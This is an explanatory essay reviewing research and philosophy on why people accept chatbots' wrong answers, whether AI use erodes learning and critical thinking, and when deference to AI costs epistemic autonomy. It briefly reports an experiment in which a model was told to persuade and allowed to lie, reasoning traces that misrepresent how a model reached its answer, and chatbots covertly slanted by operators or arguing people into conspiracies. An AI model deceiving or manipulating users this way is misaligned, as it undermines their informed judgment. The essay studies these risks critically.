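Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but found no evidence of this. The questions covered only one subject, and the sums of money were small. The researchers didn't record whether people looked anything up, so those who rejected the AI's answer may have checked it or just trusted their memory of the film.

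### Why people accept wrong answers

Fluency is one likely reason. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a smooth, plausible answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But they point out that people may instead trust the AI, or find it easier to commit to an answer once they have one in front of them, and their experiments can't separate these explanations. The researchers told the AI to answer briefly, so the effect doesn't require a long, eloquent explanation.

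Longer explanations do seem to be more persuasive, though. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI adviser was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement that the correct answer was A. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that people also can't rely on a false argument sounding weak.

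A chatbot's tone also affects whether people check its answers. A web search may turn up two pages that disagree, which gives the reader a reason to pause, but a chatbot usually gives one decisive answer and seldom responds with "I don't know." Lack and colleagues compare this to research showing that people rely on how confident a witness sounds even when the testimony contains contradictions.

Lack and colleagues are more worried about visible reasoning. Many recent models write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and chatbots often show users a summary of it under a label such as "analyzing" or "evaluating". These steps make the answers more accurate, but they don't always reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that users take the steps as evidence that the model understands, and then defer to it as they would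 to an expert. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it with an experiment, and they acknowledge that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

People also have to weigh the effort of checking against the chance of finding a mistake. If a chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers and each check takes three minutes, finding one mistake takes two and a half hours on average, and longer if the chatbot is more accurate. A user who skips those checks may be making a sensible choice, at least for questions where a mistake would do little harm.

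### Learning from a chatbot's record

People who can't judge each answer may still be able to learn how reliable the chatbot is overall. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon stops believing the display, because every wash shows whether the estimate was right.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn about AI in the same way. In their first two experiments, students answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely much more on a helpful assistant than on an unhelpful one. Over the study as a whole,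 the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded students 48% of the time, and one that had always been right was no more persuasive, at 38%.

Even after feedback, many students still trusted the assistant when they shouldn't have. In the first experiment, students had just seen the assistant make four mistakes in a row, yet it talked 61% of them out of their answer on the fifth question. That figure overstates their trust, because the fifth question was one of those they were least sure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance. The model was also instructed to persuade and allowed to lie, so these experiments are more like using a hostile chatbot than an ordinary one that makes mistakes.

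People rarely get such quick feedback in ordinary use. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait months for the result, which will also depend on many other things. Questions about history or politics may never get a clear answer. And people mostly ask about things they don't already know, so mistakes are hard for them to spot.

### When following a chatbot pays

These experiments show that people are vulnerable to wrong advice, but the experiments can't show that using AI makes people less accurate overall. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to follow it, but will do badly on questions that researchers chose because the chatbot gets them wrong.

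Shaw and Nave's results support this objection. In their first experiment, the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it averaged about 51% correct (midway between 71.0% when the advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong), while people without it averaged 45.8%. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access to the AI would improve their accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 64% of the time. That limit is so high partly because people didn't always consult the AI, and partly because many would have given the same wrong answers without it. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

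The cost of mistakes matters as well as accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man repairs old radios and has to choose a replacement part for each of 100 jobs. He can always ask the manufacturer instead, which is equivalent to saying "I don't know". Choosing the right part himself saves him £10 compared with asking, but choosing the wrong one does £90 of damage. On his own, he would choose correctly 70 times.

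| What he does | Right parts | Wrong parts | Result compared with always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts his own judgment | 70 | 30 | −£2,000 |
| Follows a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time | 80 | 20 | −£1,000 |
| Follows a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time | 95 | 5 | +£500 |

If he cared only about choosing the right part more often, following the chatbot would make sense whenever it was wrong less than 30% of the time. But following it beats asking the manufacturer only if 10 × (1 − e) is greater than 90 × e, where e is the chatbot's error rate, so e must be below 10%. At an error rate of 20%, following the chatbot is better than relying on his own judgment but much worse than asking the manufacturer.

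The average error rate also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of the parts wrong for 80 common radios and 40% wrong for 20 rare ones, or 12% overall. If he follows it every time, he gains £400 on the common radios and loses £600 on the rare ones. If he asks the manufacturer about the rare ones instead, he keeps the £400. To do that, he has to notice when a radio is unusual enough to make the chatbot unreliable, even though the chatbot's answer may sound just as sure.

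## Whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking over time

A person who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may still reason just as well later, so to find out whether relying on AI weakens people's thinking, researchers have to test them later, without the chatbot. The worry is mostly about cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list.

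Suppose an insurance clerk starts using a chatbot to assess claims. She may think less while she works, which researchers can check by measuring her effort during the task. She may also learn less than a colleague who works alone, which they can check by testing both later without AI. Or she may lose a skill she already had. To show this, researchers need to test her before she starts using the chatbot and again afterward, and compare her with people who didn't use one. The table gives made-up average scores for two groups of clerks, all tested without AI.

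| What happened | Clerks who worked without AI | Clerks who worked with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users learned less | 60 → 70 | 60 → 64 |
| AI users lost a skill | 60 → 60 | 60 → 52 |

The AI users finish behind in both cases, so a researcher who tested people only at the end couldn't tell which had happened.

Thinking less during a task isn't harmful in itself, since people use tools to save effort. Learning less is harmful, especially for students, but they can still learn the material later. Only a loss of skill would show that AI had left people worse at thinking than before. Researchers who found such a loss would still need to test people again some weeks later, because an unused skill may come back with a little practice.

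### Two surveys

Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain about how often they used AI and how much mental work they handed to digital devices. It measured their critical thinking with both self-ratings and assessed questions. People who used AI more tended to have lower critical-thinking scores, with a correlation of −0.49.

The correlation can't show that AI caused the lower scores. People who find analysis difficult may turn to AI more often. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. The participants, recruited through social media, were also unusual because 48% of them had doctorates.

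The paper also has internal problems. Another of its tables reports this correlation as −0.68. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table, on how often people do mentally demanding activities, still has the same figures for education as the table on critical-thinking scores, which is very unlikely for two different outcomes. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that chatbots may impede critical thinking.

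For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

These workers judged their own effort, and someone who trusts AI with a routine email may be right not to think hard about it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its bad advice, which fits this pattern. A small experiment, *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), also fits, with its 20 or so ChatGPT users averaging 2.95 on a five-point scale of mental engagement, compared with 4.19 for people who worked without it. All of this evidence concerns effort and trust during a task, so it can't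 show whether anyone had become a worse thinker.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. In each of three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and those who had used no tools switched to ChatGPT.

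The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays, and 83% of them couldn't quote from what they had written, compared with 11% of the other participants. When ChatGPT users switched to writing without help, these differences did not fully disappear. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

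Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists were warning against reading too much into the experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, later set out detailed objections:

- The study was too small. By their calculation it needed about 159 participants, and the fourth session, which provides the only evidence of a lingering effect, had 18.
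- Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they had allowed for chance findings.
- They counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these doesn't necessarily have a less active brain.
- Their results section has the former ChatGPT users quoting more accurately than the other group in the fourth session, and their discussion has the opposite.
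- People in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about, so practice could have affected the results.

People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help creates cognitive debt. A simpler explanation for the ChatGPT group's poor quoting is that people tend not to remember sentences they didn't compose, which is no sign of a failing memory. That group also didn't write an unaided essay at the start, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline.

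### Practicing with AI, then taking the exam without it

Bastani and colleagues' 2025 experiment is much stronger evidence, because they randomly assigned about 1,000 Turkish high school students to different ways of practicing math and then gave them an exam without AI. Some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot over four 90-minute sessions. Others had a version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot got better grades during practice but scored 17% lower on the exam than students who practiced without AI. The version that gave hints reduced this harm.

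These students learned less from their practice, presumably because the chatbot solved problems that they needed to solve themselves. They probably hadn't forgotten any math they already knew.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether withholding answers solves the problem. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, either as an immediate answer with an explanation or as encouragement and hints that led up to the answer. The students who got the answer immediately did better on the test afterward. Walker, Fesler and colleagues compare this result with Bastani's and suggest that Bastani's hints may have worked because teachers supplied the guidance, whereas Cao's came from the AI.

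### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker et al., 2026) is the most careful summary of research on AI and learning so far. Walker and colleagues judged that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected could properly test cause and effect, and 42 of those were about students' use of AI. Students generally learned more when AI explained material, guided their practice or commented on their work than when it did the work for them. But neither kind of use consistently helped or harmed learning.

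Barcaui's experiment with 85 Brazilian business students is an example of AI doing students' work for them. Those who used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group understood the material less well, though their shorter preparation time may explain much of the difference.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary use, using data from 3.2 million interactions with an American math platform. Students can easily paste a written problem into a chatbot, but not one that requires working with a graph. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the written problems when nobody was supervising them. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for written problems relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 70%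 right, this would mean about 64%. The researchers couldn't randomly assign students, but unlike the experiments, the study covers years of real schoolwork.

AI looks more helpful when students use it to understand a subject. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar subject and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI. Students with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The advantage was still there a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays produced better ones at first, but that improvement disappeared when they wrote without it. These students had chosen to use AI this way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

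Kao and colleagues measured critical thinking directly in 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders. They assigned some students to work with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, some to give one another feedback, and some to do neither. The students who used ChatGPT scored highest on critical thinking and argumentation. But in a much larger trial of 6,997 American middle school students, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that an AI tutor slowed practice and didn't improve learning overall.

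The economist David Deming read many of the same studies and became more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counted 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine of these (64%) were positive, compared with 65% of the full set. But with only 14 studies, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 84%, so this check could easily miss a serious bias. Counting studies also gives a short online session the same weight as a semester in school.

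Meta-analyses have not solved the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that combined earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in this research.

Walker and colleagues also note that most of the good studies involved college students or other adults, and that none can show whether gains last. The longest gap they mention between using AI and taking a test is 45 days, in Barcaui's study.

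### Climate decisions in the classroom

In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) tested whether AI could help 270 secondary school students weigh evidence and make decisions. The students had to work out how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI that asked questions, pressed for evidence and raised counterarguments, but would not make the decision for them. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. The researcher's team scored students' worksheets from before and after the lessons on a scale of 7 to 28.

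| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

This study is more useful than most because its middle group separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the investigation. The AI group outperformed the group with ordinary lessons by 3.4 points. The investigation accounted for 2.0 of those points, and the AI for the other 1.4, or 0.69 standard deviations.

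Even that figure may be too high. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each group, so a few good teachers could account for some of the gain. Only the AI group was briefed on how to check claims against sources, which is useful training with or without a chatbot. The scoring is also a little suspicious. Each student received seven ratings before the lessons and seven after, and in all 1,890 pairs, the second rating was never lower than the first. Some ratings should have fallen by chance, unless the scorers knew which worksheets came second. The final test came soon after the lessons, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

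### Looking for lost skills

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that programmers worked faster with AI but were then slower to understand the code and find bugs in it. This is also sometimes called cognitive debt, but it means they knew less about one program, and their programming skill may not have declined. The experiment had at most 35 participants.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trials that come closest to testing for lost ability. Across three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants could use AI for a series of problems until it was removed without warning. Everyone then worked on a few more problems alone. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved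 74% and skipped 11%.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the early problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. So in the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions before anyone could use AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

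| Second experiment | People | Final problems solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| AI group, everyone | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| AI group, used it mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| AI group, used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| AI group, said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The table isn't enough to conclude that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is harmless, because people who used the AI differently may have differed from the start. Those who said they didn't use it did 12 points better than the control group, and the AI can hardly have been the reason. They were probably better at fractions or more determined. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated, although the groups had similar scores on the easy fractions. The 6-point difference is more reliable because it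 compares everyone in the two randomly assigned groups.

It still isn't clear what those 6 points represent. The control group had just practiced 11 fraction problems themselves, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so the AI users may have missed a warm-up without losing any skill. Some may also have tried less hard because they were annoyed at losing access to the AI, and nobody earned more for correct answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues leave the question of whether such effects build up over months to further research.

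Their paper calls earlier evidence of deskilling largely correlational. It mentions Gerlich's survey and a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors are useful to study because they had the skill before AI arrived. But if their unaided performance falls after a clinic introduces AI, a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

### Calculators and search engines

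People have long worried about tools that save mental effort. Edutopia's *13 Powerful Studies That Tell the Story of AI* (2026) cites Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful because they will stop using their memories. *AI Tools in Society* reports a more recent finding by Sparrow and colleagues that people who rely on search engines tend to remember where to find information instead of the information itself.

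The usual reply is that people lose a skill they no longer need and gain time for harder work. That is reasonable for calculators. Someone who has forgotten long division can manage because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong, and she still has to decide which numbers to divide and why.

A chatbot can make those decisions too. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* points out that it can draft arguments, solve equations and summarize texts, which students are supposed to learn to do themselves. Chatbots also make mistakes, and people need judgment to notice them. Unlike a calculator, which is just as safe for someone who can no longer divide, a chatbot becomes more dangerous when its user can no longer evaluate an argument.

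People using a search engine have to do more of the thinking than people using a chatbot, because they must choose among pages and reconcile them. In 2024, Stadler and colleagues asked 91 university students to research a scientific topic for 20 minutes using either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding, but their reasoning was worse. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the students had only one session.

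The comparison with older tools can also be too pessimistic. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can explain where a student went wrong or ask her to defend her answer, so it might strengthen the same skills it could weaken, depending on how she uses it.

### A trial that could settle the question

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why neither main source of evidence is enough. AI companies have huge records of what people do with chatbots, but these don't show whether users are getting better at doing the same tasks alone. Experiments can measure that, but so far they have covered only narrow groups of people in narrow settings.

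A better trial would randomly assign adults to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that explains and asks questions, or no chatbot for at least six months. Everyone would take supervised reasoning tests without AI at the start, at the end, and after another month without AI. Researchers should use new problems, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar argument, and pay participants for correct answers, so that a low score is more likely to reflect low ability than lack of effort.

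The trial would have to be large, because even a worrying decline might be small over six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or 1,568 people in each group. If first-test scores had a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them would reduce this number to 1,568 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 800. With only 18 people in each group, as in the essay experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more. A total of 2,400 people is realistic, since Velez and colleagues kept more than 3,000 in a chatbot experiment for eight weeks.

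Keeping people away from chatbots for six months would be harder. Some would use one anyway, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect. The researchers could instead recruit regular users and pay a random half of them to stop. If that half's unaided reasoning improved compared with the other half's, AI had probably been weakening it, but the damage was reversible. If AI users' scores fell compared with the control group's and were still lower after the month without AI, that would be evidence of lasting harm.

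## When relying on an AI costs a person their epistemic autonomy

A person could do as well as ever on reasoning tests and still let a chatbot decide what she believes. Experiments can show how often people defer to AI, but we also need to know what epistemic autonomy consists of before we can say when people lose it by deferring.

Epistemic autonomy must be compatible with relying on other people. Most of us know that we have a liver and that Greenland is an island only because we trust doctors, maps and encyclopedias. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, quotes the writer C. S. Lewis: "Ninety-nine per cent of the things you believe are believed on authority." If relying on others were enough to destroy epistemic autonomy, nobody would have had any before chatbots existed.

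### Thinking for yourself and choosing whom to trust

Kant made the best-known demand that people think for themselves in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He complained that most people happily remain minors all their lives, letting a book think for them and a physician prescribe their diet. People can now use a chatbot for both. But Kant was criticizing people who could use their own understanding but were too lazy or timid to do so. His complaint doesn't obviously apply to someone who asks a doctor about a disease she has no means of diagnosing.

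Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, describes two ways to fall short of epistemic autonomy. The Maverick takes nobody's word for anything, so he knows very little and keeps mistakes that a friend could have corrected. The Codependent relies on others to answer nearly every question, including whom to ask. For Matheson, an autonomous person is good at judging when to rely on her own thinking and when to rely on other people's. She also acts on those judgments, and she does both because she cares about the truth.

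People can't choose their beliefs at will, so Matheson looks at how they conduct an inquiry, which they do control. He compares inquiry to a job application, where the applicant controls what she sends but not whether she gets the job. Someone who reads a convincing answer from a chatbot may be unable to stop herself believing it, but she chose to ask and can choose to look elsewhere.

Matheson also argues that it makes sense to defer to other people when they have better evidence or more skill, and to think for yourself when you are the expert or want to understand something and not just know the answer.

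### When an expert's word replaces your own reasons

Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) defends much stronger deference. On her view, once I recognize someone as an authority on a subject, the fact that the authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this the pre-emption thesis. It applies only if I have judged, as conscientiously as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out myself. Zagzebski thinks that believing an authority follows from autonomy, because a person who governs herself well will see when someone else knows better.

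The main argument for pre-emption is that always following a more reliable source gives a better track record than sometimes overriding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app correctly sorts 90% of moles into harmless and suspicious, while its user gets 60% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 42 moles in every 100, and the app will be right about 36 of those. If the user always follows the app, she gets 90 right. If she goes with her own opinion in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 75.

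Critics reply that an authority may not know everything the other person knows. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

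Discarding your own reasons also loses information. Jäger reports an argument by Katherine Dormandy that an authority's opinion supports a belief better when combined with an independent reason of your own. In the mole example, the app is right 93% of the time when the user agrees with it and 86% when she doesn't. A user who ignored her own opinion would be 90% sure either way. She would classify moles just as accurately, since the app is still more likely to be right than she is when they disagree, but she wouldn't know which ones most needed a doctor's attention.

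Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but doubts that the track-record argument justifies it. He points out that a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgment, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that we should follow her when she does. This reply works for a doctor who admits she isn't sure, but less well for a chatbot that seldom declines to answer.

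### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks trust between people makes authority stronger. Lack and colleagues put maps and calculators in a different category, because people trust these tools for their design and calibration without crediting them with expertise or judgment. People talk to a chatbot much as they would to an expert, so they may treat it as one without asking what it has been tested on.

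In "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025), the philosopher Rico Hauswald considers whether AI systems could be such authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some might qualify, if an authority must be reliable and better placed to know but doesn't need beliefs or intentions. But he thinks that replacing one's own reasons with an AI's output would be even riskier than replacing them with a human expert's judgment. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. The system also doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, so they get less warning when it is wrong. And if a doctor drops her own reasoning in favor of a diagnosis the system doesn't explain, she has no other reasoning to replace it with.

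That last objection applies more to image-reading software than to chatbots, which readily give reasons, even if those reasons don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice they should defer to a proven system unless one of these conditions applies:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
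- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

When none of these applies, the user defers, so Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than it first appears. Unlike pre-emption, it requires her to keep watching for exceptions, which Lange hopes will also stop experts from losing their skills. He admits that few current AI systems meet his standard, though he thinks some come close, such as narrow medical imaging tools and some closely audited systems in finance and engineering. A general chatbot has particular trouble meeting his first condition, because it answers questions about everything and its users rarely know which subjects anyone has tested it on.

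Other philosophers doubt that a machine can be an authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. Mizrahi (2025) objects to treating language models as authorities because nobody can hold them accountable (*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*). Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them.

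We reasonably believe a thermometer, even though it accepts no responsibility for its readings either. Sparrow et al. could reply that its manufacturer does. On that view, a patient has better grounds for believing a diagnostic system that her hospital takes responsibility for than an equally accurate chatbot whose maker disclaims responsibility for its medical advice. Someone who cares only about track records would find the two equally believable.

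### Does giving reasons respect autonomy?

The worry extends beyond deference, because chatbots also change minds by argument. A chatbot that offers facts and reasons appears to leave the decision to the listener. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which roughly fits this description, from manipulation, which includes exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts. The paper also separates harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process, so manipulation can wrong someone even when it leads her to a true belief.

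A conversation full of factual claims is hard to place on either side of that line. In the comparison with champion debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. At three minutes per claim, checking them all would take nearly two hours. A listener who doesn't check them is deferring to the chatbot about the facts and judging only what follows from them. Even if every claim is true, the chatbot has selected the facts that the listener reasons about.

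Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may also trust an AI just because it gives an explanation, even if the explanation is random and has nothing to do with the output.

The user may also not know who is influencing what the chatbot says. A voter who reads a party's leaflet can allow for the party's motives, but she has no reason to do the same with a chatbot whose operator has told it, in a hidden system prompt, to support one side.

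Defenders of persuasion by facts can reply that teachers and newspapers also select what they tell people, and nobody checks most of it. If that were enough to destroy autonomy, schooling would destroy it too. Unlike someone reading a leaflet, a chatbot's user can also ask for the strongest opposing case. Persuasion doesn't have to depend on the number of claims either, since Costello and colleagues found no sign that shorter replies were worse at reducing conspiracy beliefs.

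These replies refute the idea that any persuasion by an AI is manipulation. They don't cover the hidden system prompt, because a pupil usually knows what her school is for, while a chatbot's user may not know what its operator wants. Persuading someone with facts respects their judgment best when there are few enough facts to check and they know the operator's aims.

### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

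Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted to test AI influence without first deciding which opinions are correct, so in *DeliberationBench* they compared it with deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to change people's minds because participants hear opposing views and mostly change their opinions for reasons they recognize as good.

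The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behavior. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner. The rest chatted with it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

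About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the random variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice.

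The comparison with the polls is more informative. Proposals that gained support after public deliberation also tended to gain it after conversations with AI. If there were no relationship, a match this close would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the general political questions and 1% for the questions about chatbots. The travel group did not show this pattern, so merely using a chatbot or thinking about the issues doesn't explain it.

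This is mildly reassuring about the direction in which chatbots push people when not instructed to persuade, but it is much weaker evidence about autonomy. If deliberation raised support for nuclear power, a chatbot that raised support by inventing safety statistics would match the poll as well as one that gave people the real figures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different processes can produce similar changes, and they advise developers not to train models to match the benchmark. They also point out that deliberation has its own biases, since somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than deliberation.

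### Four people and their chatbots

A woman asks a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor about a rash. It answers that the rash is harmless, but she feels uneasy. Zagzebski would have her set the feeling aside if she has good reason to think the chatbot is more reliable about rashes than she is. Lange would first have her consider whether she has information the chatbot lacks, such as that she started a new medicine last week. The mole example also suggests that her unease is a reason to see a doctor, even if the chatbot is usually right. Neither Zagzebski nor Lange would say that she loses autonomy just by asking. For Matheson, her autonomy depends on whether she chose a good source, and a patient who picks a chatbot because it always tells her not to worry has chosen badly.

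A voter might ask an AI for a summary of two candidates and get one that leaves out her favorite's unpaid taxes. She reads it carefully and makes up her own mind, so Kant's charge of laziness hardly applies to her. She has also been conscientious, as Zagzebski asks. Matheson objects to Zagzebski's account that managing your reliance well takes more than doing your best. But he also accepts that a good choice can depend on the evidence a person has, and nothing the voter saw suggested a slant.

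Matheson more helpfully distinguishes autonomy as a character trait, which this voter may have in full, from autonomy as a right to conduct an inquiry without interference. If an operator slanted the summary on purpose, he interfered with her inquiry, although she did nothing wrong. Teaching her to think more critically might not have protected her.

Conspiracy believers are the hardest case for pre-emption. Suppose a man trusts a video host who says the Moon landings were faked. Jäger describes Jennifer Lackey's objection that people who grow up in irrational communities will choose irrational authorities, and pre-emption then requires them to set aside the reasons that could correct them. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't real authorities because they don't know more than their followers, but he concedes that this is no practical help to someone who has picked the wrong one.

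If a chatbot then argues the man out of his belief, as chatbots often can, he has arguably gained autonomy, because he has now considered reasons that he had missed because of his loyalty to the host. But he may only have moved his trust from the host to the chatbot. Chatbots can also argue people into conspiracy theories, so changing his mind after hearing arguments doesn't prove that he weighed them well. A better test is whether he can explain what was wrong with his old evidence and spot the same mistake in another video.

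Finally, a student accepts every answer her chatbot gives. She closely resembles Matheson's Codependent, yet if the chatbot is right more often than she is, the track-record argument favors following it every time. The accounts disagree less about her than they seem to, because a student needs to understand her subject as well as hold true beliefs about it. Zagzebski, as Matheson quotes her, says that nobody can simply give another person understanding, although a good teacher can create the conditions for it. Jäger thinks that some authorities, like Socrates, do their job by helping people see how their own reasons fit together. A chatbot could do that for the student if she asked.

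A student may be happy to defer to an AI, but that doesn't settle whether she is autonomous. Matheson borrows Marina Oshana's example of Harriet, a housewife who enjoys being subservient because the people around her have taught her that she is inferior to her husband. *A relational account of intellectual autonomy* (2019) argues that autonomy requires a sense of being an equal member of the community of people who share and test knowledge. A student who defers because she thinks her own reasoning is worthless lacks that sense, even if every answer she copies is correct.

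### When millions of people ask the same few models

Relying on an AI can be sensible for each person and still be bad for the group. Suppose nine doctors independently choose between two possible diagnoses, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each doctor will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time because all nine give the same answer. The patient also can no longer treat agreement between the doctors as extra evidence for a diagnosis. Matheson gives a similar reason for experts to think for themselves within their own field.

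Hila (2025) also treats justification as shared by a group, and distinguishes understanding the reasons for a belief from getting the belief from a reliable source. A society can manage with most people getting most of their knowledge from reliable sources, as long as some people still examine the reasons. This becomes dangerous when the people who examine the reasons consult the same chatbot as everyone else.

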